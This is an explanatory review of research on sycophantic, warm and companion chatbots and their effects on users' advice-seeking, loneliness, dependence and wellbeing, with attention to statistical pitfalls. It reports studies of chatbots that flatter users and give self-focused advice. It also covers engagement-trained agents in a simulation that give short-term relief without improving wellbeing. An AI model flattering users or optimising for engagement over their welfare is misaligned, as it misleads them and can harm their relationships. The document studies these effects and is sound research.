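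Both differences are small, at 0.19 standard deviations ($d$) for advice-seeking and 0.20 for satisfaction. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.20 means a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The satisfaction result needs replication more than the advice-seeking result, because satisfaction was a secondary outcome, one of many things the team measured, while they had named advice-seeking in advance as a primary outcome.

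The researchers argue that effects of this size could still matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is right if the effects carry over to ordinary use, but the study concentrated on conversations where affirmation was most likely to make a difference. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and spreadsheet help will receive far less affirmation. The advice-seeking result doesn't seem to depend on a small vulnerable group, though, because the researchers did not detect larger effects on the primary outcomes among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice.

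### Have people's preferences changed?

The shift in advice-seeking is weaker evidence of preference drift than it appears. Before the study, the researchers asked people about taking problems to AI chatbots in general, but the weekly question was about the particular chatbot they had been given. A more likeable chatbot would score higher on that question even if nobody's tastes had changed. Because the two questions differed, the researchers left the pre-study answers out of their main analysis. Including those answers led to the same conclusion, but it doesn't show whether people's tastes had changed or they had simply learned that this chatbot was pleasant to talk to.

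The timing also fits learning, since the shift appeared early in the three weeks and then held steady. If each session had made people a little keener on AI advice, the gap between the groups should have widened each week. A quick change can still last, but the study ended at three weeks, when people were still using the chatbots or had only just finished. A better test would be to ask people about AI advice in general a month later.

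Lower satisfaction with human company is more likely to reflect a change in what people value, because the question doesn't mention the chatbot. But satisfaction can fall either because someone's standards have risen or because their relationships have got worse.

### Why friends might come to seem less satisfying

The researchers explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by comparing it with other recent ones. Suppose the evening user tells a sycophantic chatbot about the quarrel with her sister, and it grasps her side at once. The next day she tells a friend, who mixes up the details, asks whether the sister might have a point, and then wants to talk about his own week. He is behaving as he always has, but he now compares badly with the chatbot. A contrast effect would explain how people could spend as much time with others as before but enjoy it less. It also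 fits the extra effort that people expected after a single affirming conversation.

Another possibility is that the human company really did get worse. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmed participants were less willing to apologise. A few weeks of acting on such advice could make the evening user's conversations with her sister colder, and her lower satisfaction would then reflect a real change. She might also tell her friends less because she has already talked the problem through. Researchers could test these explanations by asking friends and relatives to rate the same conversations. If only the chatbot user's ratings fell, that would favour the contrast effect, but if both people's ratings fell, the relationship itself had probably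 suffered.

The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. In the study of expected effort, they considered four such steps: how helpful the AI seemed, how much certainty it gave, how easy it was to talk to and how well understood people felt. The usual calculation multiplies two numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the sycophantic chatbot makes people feel one point more understood, and that each extra point goes with 0.3 points more expected effort. The effect that passes through feeling understood is then

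$$1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$$

Random assignment supports the first number but not the second, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel understood. A woman whose husband listens badly may feel unusually well understood by any chatbot and also expect, with good reason, a hard conversation with him. Enough people like her could produce the 0.3 even if feeling understood did not affect anyone's expectations. The four steps also tend to occur together, since a chatbot that is easy to talk to will probably seem understanding, so the analysis can attribute one step's effect to another. Even a clear mediation result would therefore show only that an explanation fits the data, whereas the randomised comparison shows that the chatbot changed people's expectations. Researchers could test the explanation directly by varying how well the chatbot understands people while keeping approval constant. One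 version could accurately restate the user's problem without taking her side, and another could take her side but get the details wrong.

### Does the chatbot take time away from people?

Time with others did change in an experiment where people gave up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to abstain from AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group spent more time socialising, met more people in person and became slightly less lonely. The fall in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI.

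The two experiments test different things. In the three-week study, the no-chatbot group answered only the opening and closing surveys, so the weekly figures compare one chatbot with another. If every chatbot cut time with friends by half an hour a week, that comparison would show no difference. Participants could also keep using AI as usual outside the sessions, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked people to give up something already part of their routine.

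Affirmation also probably doesn't explain most of what Zhao and colleagues found, since 84% of their participants used AI mainly for productivity. People who gave up AI described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. AI could therefore reduce contact with other people by being useful, and separately make the remaining contact less satisfying by being flattering. Training a less sycophantic model could reduce the second effect but would do little about the first.

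### What people pick when they can compare

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 59%, so the sycophantic chatbot was clearly the favourite, but a large minority chose one of the others.

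People who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often gave objectivity as a reason. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where each person saw only one kind of reply, participants described affirming chatbots as fair and objective about as often as disapproving ones. Trying several chatbots in a row may help people notice flattery, but a majority still picked the flattering one. The researchers conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

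A single choice reveals a preference but can't show that it has changed. These people may always have liked affirmation. Their choices do show what a developer would record by asking users to compare chatbots after a few minutes, and Anderson and colleagues warn that such one-off tests reveal much more about immediate appeal than about delayed consequences. To detect whether a chatbot changes people's preferences, researchers would have to offer the same choice before and after three weeks with an assigned chatbot.

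### Why did feeling understood rise in one study and fall in the other?

People in the three-week study felt more understood by the chatbot over time, while people in the relationship-seeking trial felt less understood each week. Warm chatbots in the trial still made people feel more understood than cold ones did, so the two studies appear to conflict only on the effect of repeated use.

Most of the decline in the trial had little to do with relationship-seeking. The average fall across all the chatbots, including the cold ones, was 1.70 points a week. Each additional unit of dose added 0.50 points to the weekly fall. The warm chatbots averaged 1.5 units more than the cold ones, so the decline with them was only about 0.75 points a week steeper. Something all the participants shared, such as the schedule, topics or questions, probably accounts for the rest.

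The two studies differed in topic and schedule. Half of the people in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* spent the month debating UK policy with a chatbot that argued for each proposal, so it had little chance to understand them personally. In the three-week study, everyone talked about personal dilemmas, and there were 12 sessions instead of 20. Emotional topics made people in the month-long trial feel 3.5 points more understood on average than political ones did.

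The treatments also differed in what the chatbot talked about. A sycophantic chatbot talks about the user and takes the user's side. The relationship-seeking chatbot also talked about itself, describing feelings and experiences it had never had, which may have sounded hollow by the third week. But steering also made the model more sycophantic. If affirmation alone made people feel steadily more understood, stronger steering should have slowed the decline, but it sped it up. Either the chatbot's talk about itself outweighed the benefit of the extra agreement, or affirmation makes people feel steadily more understood only in conversations about their own problems.

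The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict too. The trial averaged people's agreement with three statements: that they felt connected to the AI, that it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and that it really understood them. People could feel less connected as the novelty faded but more understood. However, answers to the three statements were strongly correlated (0.73 to 0.79), so wording is unlikely to explain all of the conflict. Researchers could check this and the effect of topic without a new experiment by tracking weekly answers to the third statement among only the trial participants who discussed emotional matters.

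## Does ordinary long-term use lead to dependence or loneliness?

In the experiments on warmth and affirmation, researchers decided which chatbot people talked to and how often. Ordinary users decide this for themselves, and someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night probably differed from other people before she installed it. Surveys therefore find differences between heavy users, light users and non-users that the chatbot may not have caused.

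### Why users would be lonelier anyway

Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Half of them use a companion app, as do a tenth of everyone else, and the app has no effect on loneliness. Then 100 of its 180 users (56%) are lonely, compared with 12% of the 820 people who don't use it. A survey would find users more than four times as likely to be lonely. If the app instead cured a fifth of its lonely users, 44% of users would still be lonely, so the survey would make the app look harmful even though it had helped.

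Researchers call this self-selection, and it also affects how much people use a chatbot. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week of a study may talk to his chatbot for longer and end the month lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start doesn't account for the break-up, which came later.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. Most signs of emotional content were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the same team randomly assigned people to voice or text in a trial, the text conversations had the most emotional content. One analysis counted conversations and the other counted messages, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the reversal is probably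 due to self-selection. People who choose to speak to ChatGPT may differ from those who type, or may use it for different things.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

The trial's 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with GPT-4o over four weeks. The researchers asked them to talk to it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person a daily personal prompt, a daily impersonal prompt or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

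Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that no assigned condition had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

An earlier version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. The adjustment is questionable because the voice changed how long people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16.

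Suppose neither voice nor time affects loneliness, but lonely people talk for longer. Say a typical person talks for four minutes by text or six by voice, and a lonely person for six by text or eight by voice. Among people who talk for six minutes, the text users are lonely and the voice users are typical, so voice seems to protect against loneliness. This would produce the pattern in the first version, but may not fully explain it.

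The same figures provide a weak test of whether time with the chatbot does harm. Random assignment to the engaging voice increased daily use by about 40% compared with text, yet this group was not significantly worse off. If longer use caused the poor outcomes seen in heavy users, some of that harm should have appeared here too. But the extra time was less than two minutes a day, and the voice might have had benefits that offset the harm, so the test can't rule out damage from much heavier use.

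Daily use averaged 5.32 minutes and ranged from about one minute to nearly 28, so this trial, like the relationship-seeking one, doesn't cover very heavy use. In *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, an article republished by MIT Media Lab, Fang said the team was wary of people drawing strong conclusions from the link with heavier use.

Across all the conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the month and also spent slightly less time with others. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays, as the earlier version acknowledges. The trial took its baseline scores for dependence and problematic use after participants had already used the chatbot for a week, so the analysis would have counted any dependence that developed in the first few days as part of the baseline.

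### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Alongside the trial, Phang and colleagues studied people who used ChatGPT of their own accord. They compared heavy users of its Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of that mode's users, and used classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations so that no one had to read them. Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence.

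In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were only slightly more likely than the other group to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in both groups saw it as a friend or found it more comfortable than people. The survey was a voluntary pop-up on the website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed people who mainly talked to ChatGPT on their phones.

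Phang and colleagues also tracked about 6,000 heavy users for three months. People entered this group by ranking among the top 1,000 for voice messages on a particular day, and stayed in it for the rest of the study. People selected on an unusually busy day will tend to use the service less afterwards, so a fall in their use would be weak evidence that people tire of voice chat, while a rise would be more surprising.

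### Replika against word games

A trial with a group that used no chatbot can address loneliness more directly. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

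The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but the difference had gone by day 21. The questions were about wanting someone to talk to "right now", so it's unclear whether people wanted a person or the chatbot.

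With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would usually have missed a small effect. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice the drop in social satisfaction found in the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots. The result makes a large average effect on loneliness over three weeks unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller ones.

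Guingrich and Graziano then checked whether people kept using Replika or playing the word games after the payments stopped. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered (22%) had used it again after the trial, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). Six people were still using Replika, while 26 were still playing the games.

This is good evidence that three weeks of Replika doesn't turn most people into habitual users. It also complements the relationship-seeking trial, which recorded people's intentions to seek AI companionship but not what they did later. The comparison is less useful for judging addiction, since someone can do a crossword every morning for years without being dependent on it. Dependence might also develop mainly in people who seek out a companion, and the researchers recruited participants from a panel of paid survey-takers.

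People who initially wanted more company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike thought it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. But their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no such relationship. They may have noticed benefits that the scale missed, or people who like a chatbot may be inclined to credit it with helping. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn affects their social lives. They did not randomly assign people to see it that way, so their mediation analysis cannot establish this.

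### Relief, advice and what remains after three weeks

In short experiments published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, AI companions eased loneliness. This is consistent with the Replika result, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without changing how lonely she is in general. Brief relief could help explain dependence if people keep returning for it while their loneliness never improves. But people also return to music and hot baths for brief relief, so the relief itself is not a sign of harm.

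In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up 2,302 UK adults two to three weeks after a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had also received suggestions.

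Discussing a problem left people with slightly lower wellbeing straight after the conversation than discussing hobbies did (0.09 lower on a combined score). By the follow-up, the difference had almost vanished (−0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Some chatbots had access to people's survey answers and personal details. This access increased advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly raised wellbeing at follow-up compared with chatbots without it, but it did not make people better off than the hobby group.

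People who followed the advice did improve more than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies, and for them the gap was if anything larger. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

The depression and anxiety questionnaires had clinical cut-offs. About 6 to 8% of people in each condition, including the one where people only chatted about hobbies, moved from below a cut-off to above it. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so chatting itself could have caused some harm. But each person had only one 20-minute chat, so ordinary changes in mood are a more likely explanation.

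Reported rates of following the AI's advice were above 60% even when the problem was severe or the stakes were high. This suggests people readily rely on AI, but following advice once doesn't show that someone is unable to manage without it. The study offers limited reassurance about ordinary products because the team filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one such reply.

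### Following people for a year

Few trials last longer than a month, and nobody could ethically assign people to years of intensive AI companionship. Researchers can instead survey the same people repeatedly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, is a 12-month survey study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries.

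A common way to analyse such surveys is to fit two equations, in which $L$ is loneliness, $U$ is use of AI for companionship and $t$ is the round of the survey:

$$L_{t+1} = aL_t + bU_t + \text{error}$$

$$U_{t+1} = cU_t + dL_t + \text{error}$$

If $b$ is positive, among equally lonely people, those who use AI more tend to be lonelier at the next survey. If $d$ is positive, among people who use AI equally, those who are lonelier tend to use it more later. In the town with the useless app, $d$ could be positive while $b$ was zero.

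When both numbers are positive, people often describe the result as a vicious circle. Its strength depends on the product of the two. If each were 0.1, one extra point of loneliness would lead to 0.1 extra points of use at the next survey, which would add only 0.01 points of loneliness at the survey after that. Most of the person's later loneliness would come from the original loneliness persisting, which $a$ measures.

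Timing does not prove causation either. A woman whose friends are gradually moving away might start using a companion in spring and be lonelier by autumn, and $b$ would be positive even if the app had no effect on her. The equations also mix differences between people with changes within one person. If some people are always both lonelier and keener on AI, a simple version of the analysis can make it look as if use causes loneliness, unless it includes a separate term for each person's usual level.

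Social media offers another way to study people over time. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) argues that interviews and surveys capture users' impressions, which memory may distort and which reveal little about long-term effects. It instead uses Reddit posts to run a quasi-experiment, which generally means comparing people who took something up with similar people who did not, without random assignment. Matching people on what they have written reduces self-selection bias, but two people with similar posts may have had quite different reasons for using or not using a companion.

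### The Character.AI survey

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the survey most often cited as a warning about companions, is even weaker evidence because it measured everyone only once. It surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

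People who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users (a coefficient of −0.48, with an interval from −0.70 to −0.25), but more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. The measure of intensity, adapted from one for Facebook, covered attitudes as well as habits, including whether people were proud of using chatbots. People who are proud of using chatbots may well be happier than people who are ashamed of it, even if both groups spend the same amount of time on them.

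Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. Among people with other motives, wellbeing was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of extra intensity. Among companionship users, the difference was about zero (0.30 − 0.31), so intensive companionship users were no worse off than light ones. The link was stronger among intensive users because those with other motives had higher wellbeing than light users with the same motives.

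More troublingly, companionship users who were more willing to disclose personal matters had lower wellbeing (0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30 per standard deviation). But people in distress have more distressing things to disclose, and high-disclosure conversations often concerned emotional distress, sometimes including suicidal thoughts. Neither pattern was significant when the team classified people by how they described their chatbot instead of by their stated motive.

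People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, as in the example of the town. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use was worse or better for these people than for others (an interaction of 0.07, $p = 0.51$). The interval around that estimate runs from −0.14 to 0.28, so a modest difference is still possible, but they also report an equivalence test, which they interpret as ruling out a meaningful one.

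Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which covers the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives a different impression, reporting that intense use among people with smaller social networks was associated with poor wellbeing. The 2025 manuscript does report an interaction between intensity and network size, and its coefficients imply the following wellbeing scores, relative to a user who is average on both. "Small" networks and "light" use are one standard deviation below average, and "large" networks and "heavy" use are one above.

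| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Heavy users with small networks had below-average wellbeing, but light users with small networks were much worse off. Having few close friends accounts for the low scores in the top row, and heavy use went with higher wellbeing in both rows, especially the top one. The survey cannot establish causes in either direction, so this doesn't show that heavy use helps isolated people. But at least in the manuscript's figures, heavy use by isolated people is not the warning sign that the article suggests.

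Zhang and colleagues suggest that causation could run either way. Relying on chatbots for companionship may get people out of the habit of turning to others, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and use it intensively. The headline's claim that companions "may worsen loneliness" reflects only the first possibility.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

The 2026 *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies, mentioned earlier, supports the sceptical case because it found no proof of a distinct addiction. Enjoying something, using it often and missing it when it goes are all common in healthy friendships and hobbies. Addiction usually means that someone has trouble stopping and carries on despite serious harm.

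Several trials fit this view. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants stopped using Replika when the study ended. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which people encouraged to have social and emotional conversations with AI became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. In a three-week study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku. They liked it less over time and did not come to see it as a friend, though Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots.

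But some users describe experiences much closer to dependence. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika users who felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to attend to, which sometimes harmed their mental health. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* cites reports of people who put their chatbot before their real relationships. Someone who keeps talking to a chatbot out of guilt and would be relieved to stop fits the usual meaning of dependence better than someone who enjoys a nightly chat.

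The trials and the user accounts can both be right because they come from different people. The trials recruited broadly, and 71.5% of the people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion chatbot. Participants who had used one finished the trial with higher scores for dependence and problematic use, but they may have been prone to dependence before they tried one. Interviews and online forums attract people with strong experiences, so they can show that some users feel trapped but not how many.

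Small trials are also likely to miss a rare problem. Seventy-eight people completed Guingrich and Graziano's trial with the chatbot Replika. If 2% of people who tried Replika became dependent, there would be about a one in five chance that a group that size included none of them. One or two cases would hardly affect the group's average. So the trials give good reason to doubt that companions are addictive for most people, but not to dismiss those who say they cannot stop.

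### What the dependence scales measure

Researchers have measured dependence in quite different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence scale (Fang and colleagues) | Distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot | Whether the person still benefits from it |
| Problematic use scale (Fang and colleagues) | Excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences | Heavy reliance that has not yet caused obvious trouble |
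| Conversation classifier (Phang and colleagues) | Language that hints at relying on the chatbot for validation or support | People who rely on it without saying so |
| Use four weeks later (Guingrich and Graziano) | Whether people kept using it without being paid | Whether they would find it hard to stop |

The emotional dependence scale draws on research into dependence between people, so it suits the Replika users who felt responsible for their chatbot, but not the ChatGPT customers who objected to losing a model they had built their work around. Both groups might say they depend on AI, but they would mean different things.

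The average score on this scale was only 1.45 out of 5 after a week of the MIT and OpenAI trial. Most people scored near the bottom, so a rise in the average could mean that many people became a little fonder of the chatbot or that a few came to need it badly. It would be more informative to know what share of people scored high and whether the same people kept scoring high.

Problematic use is closer to what people usually mean by addiction, because it includes harm, but measuring it requires users to recognise the harm and attribute it to the chatbot. A man who sleeps badly after talking to a companion until two in the morning may blame his job. Another who has read about AI addiction may worry about a habit that is doing him no harm.

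None of these measures tracks whether people keep wanting the chatbot after they stop enjoying it or benefiting from it. The evening user might score high for emotional dependence because she would miss her conversations, even if they help her and she gets on better with her sister. Someone else might open the app every night out of habit, get nothing from it and feel no distress at the thought of losing it. He would score low on the same scale, although his use fits the idea of dependence better than hers.

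## Has preference maximisation pushed wellbeing past harmful thresholds?

Someone can depend on a chatbot and still be doing well, so a dependence score does not show whether they have come to harm. To detect harm, researchers need a measure of wellbeing and a threshold beyond which a score is worrying. No trial appears to have compared the number of threshold violations among users of a model trained on user preferences and users of one trained another way. It is therefore not known whether preference optimisation causes violations. Most chatbot trials report average scores, which can stay flat while a minority of users get much worse.

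### Limits that can disagree

Suppose the evening user fills in the WHO-5, a five-question wellbeing scale that runs from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and scores 52 one month and 48 the next. She has crossed a clinical cut-off, because a score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing. But four points is the smallest possible fall on the scale. It could mean only that she felt cheerful less than half the time instead of more than half.

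Her friend's WHO-5 score falls from 84 to 60. This is still above the cut-off, but the 24-point drop is more than twice the smallest meaningful change, usually taken to be 10 points. A researcher who counted only people who fell below the cut-off would count her but not her friend.

A developer can also set a constraint in advance, such as refusing to release a model if it makes the wellbeing scores of more than one extra user in a hundred fall by 10 points. Han and colleagues recommended a similar check at Meta, but theirs would block releases that lowered the rate of hearts. Developers still have to judge how much risk is acceptable, because a questionnaire can't determine how many harmed users are too many.

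### Where the cut-offs come from

The table lists limits that researchers commonly use. High scores are good on the WHO-5 and bad on the other scales.

| Scale | Measures | Range | Common cut-off | Change that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Wellbeing | 0–100 | Below 50 | 10 points |
| PHQ-4 | Depression and anxiety | 0–12 | 6 or more | No standard figure |
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 0–27 | 10 or more | 5 or 6 points |
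| GAD-7 | Anxiety | 0–21 | 10 or more | 4 or 5 points |
| UCLA, 20 questions | Loneliness | 20–80 | No agreed figure | No standard figure |

WHO (2024), which owns the WHO-5, treats a score below 50 as a reason to assess someone further, not as a diagnosis. Some researchers use a much lower cutoff for depression, such as the 28 used in *Understanding Components of Therapeutic Alliance and Well-Being*, a study of a digital mental health service. That study and *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, which followed hospital employees, both use the 10-point figure for change. *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015), a review of 213 articles, concluded that the scale works for screening for depression and for measuring outcomes in trials.

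The PHQ-4 combines two questions about depression with two about anxiety. CAPC's *PHQ-4* labels totals of 6 to 8 as moderate distress and 9 to 12 as severe. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Four item patient health questionnaire anxiety and depression*, a score of 6 is a "yellow flag" at about the 96th percentile of the general population, and 9 is a "red flag" at the 99th. Percentiles show how unusual a score is, not how ill the person is. *A 4-item measure of depression and anxiety* gives percentiles for the two halves of the scale but did not include diagnostic interviews to check them against.

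Even a cut-off validated against diagnoses will flag many healthy people. *Psychometric assessment of EQ-5D-5L and ReQoL measures* reports that a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identifies 88% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out in 88% of people without it. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, it would flag 88 of the depressed people and 108 of the others.

Researchers also differ on how much change matters, partly because they ask different questions. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy* requires 6 points on the PHQ-9 for a reliable change, one too large to attribute to measurement error. *Depression and Anxiety Outcomes in a Technology-Enabled Psychotherapy Practice* requires 5, whether patients improve or get worse. But in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, patients who felt slightly better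 had improved by only about 2 points more than patients who felt the same. People can apparently notice changes too small for the questionnaire to establish in any one person.

Several of these limits come from patients recovering in treatment and may not suit people who are getting worse. One of the *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research describes a study of 72 adults with ADHD. On its symptom scale, a worsening of 6 points counted as meaningful, while an improvement had to reach 7. The difference is small and the study concerns a different condition, but a limit based on recovering patients might miss some real harm.

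Cut-offs for loneliness vary most. A score of 45 on the 20-question UCLA scale counts as moderate loneliness in *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms* and high loneliness in *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults*. It counts as normal in *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students*, where greater loneliness starts at 60. Chatbot studies often use shorter forms, and *Measuring loneliness* notes that few researchers have compared how many people the short and long forms classify as lonely. A trial can still compare two groups that answered the same form if the researchers choose the cut-off before they see the data.

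### What an average can hide

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that 20% of people are past a cut-off. The cut-off then lies 0.84 standard deviations (SD) from the mean. If a chatbot makes everyone worse by $\delta$ standard deviations, the share of people past the cut-off becomes

$$1 - \Phi(0.84 - \delta)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. A shift of 0.05 SD, which most trials would miss, raises the share from 20% to 21.4%, or 14 extra people in every thousand.

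Now suppose the chatbot has no effect on 98% of people and lowers the wellbeing of the other 2% by one standard deviation. The mean moves by only 0.02 SD, but the share of the affected group past the cut-off rises from 20% to 56%.

| Effect of the chatbot | Mean worsens by | Share past the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.0% |
| Everyone worsens by 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 21.4% |
| 2% worsen by 1 SD, the rest unaffected | 0.02 SD | 20.7% |
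| 5% worsen by 1 SD, the rest improve by 0.053 SD | 0 | 20.4% |

In the bottom row, one person in twenty has become much worse off, but the mean is unchanged. The number of people past the cut-off hardly changes either, because people who improve slightly and cross back offset most of those who newly cross it. Researchers would have to count the people whose scores fell by a large amount to find this pattern.

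In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, the interval for their effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. An average loss of 0.05 SD, the harmful end of that range, could mean that everyone got very slightly worse, or that 5% of users lost a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. If other users benefited, the harmed group could be larger.

Counting crossings in a single group would mislead in the other direction, because people's scores go up and down anyway. If scores a month apart have a correlation of 0.8, about 7% of people will newly cross the cut-off over the month and another 7% will cross back, even if the group as a whole doesn't change. Luettgau and colleagues' study of personal advice found new crossings at about that rate, even among people who had only chatted about hobbies. Researchers can only tell how many crossings a chatbot caused by comparing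 randomised groups.

### What the trials counted

Luettgau and colleagues counted how often wellbeing crossed harmful thresholds, but they did not vary how the model was trained, so their figures cannot show the effect of preference optimisation.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* collected much of the data needed to count how many people crossed a harmful threshold. Before and after the trial, participants completed a four-question measure of depression and anxiety, the eight-question UCLA loneliness scale, a six-question scale of social connection and the WHO-5 wellbeing index. The paper reports average differences between groups on combined scores, but not how many people crossed a cut-off on any scale. Its number needed to harm counts people with the dependency profile, who could still have high wellbeing scores.

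The team could presumably count how many participants passed a harmful cut-off from the answers it already has. This would be worth doing, but it would detect only a large effect. Roughly 730 people finished the trial with a relationship-seeking chatbot and about as many with a relationship-avoiding one. With groups of that size, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 26% in the share of people past a cut-off, and would usually miss a rise to 24% or less. The analysis would also test the effect of relationship-seeking behaviour, so it would bear on preference training only if such training produces that behaviour.

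### Are satisfied users better off?

Training on preferences would be less worrying if the replies people like also improved their wellbeing. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, looks for such a link in the conversations of 52 people from Guingrich and Graziano's three-week Replika trial. It labels 36,027 turns using 16 codes for the chatbot's behaviour and 28 for the user's, then compares the codes with participants' reported preferences and wellbeing.

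Preference did not correlate with wellbeing. How much people liked Replika was associated with some features of their writing, including closer language about the relationship and praise for the chatbot, but also negative self-talk, distress and repetitive negative thinking. A largely separate set of distress markers was associated with declining scores for self-esteem, social health and loneliness.

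This is a small student study that has not been peer reviewed. With 52 people, a study will usually miss a correlation weaker than about 0.27, so a modest link between satisfaction and wellbeing could easily exist. With 44 codes, we would expect about two to correlate with any given outcome by chance, unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

The comparison between people also doesn't show whether the reply a person prefers tends to leave that person better off, which matters most for training because a reward model learns from preferences between replies. The keenest Replika users may be no better off than the others, while each user still benefits more from the replies she likes than from those she dislikes. If the thesis is right, a developer can't treat satisfaction as a sign of wellbeing. But the absence of a correlation doesn't support the further claim that raising satisfaction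 makes people worse off.

### A simulation that assumes the harm

*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, ICLR 2026 workshop) simulates a person whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. It compares agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing. The engagement-trained agents learned to give immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state.

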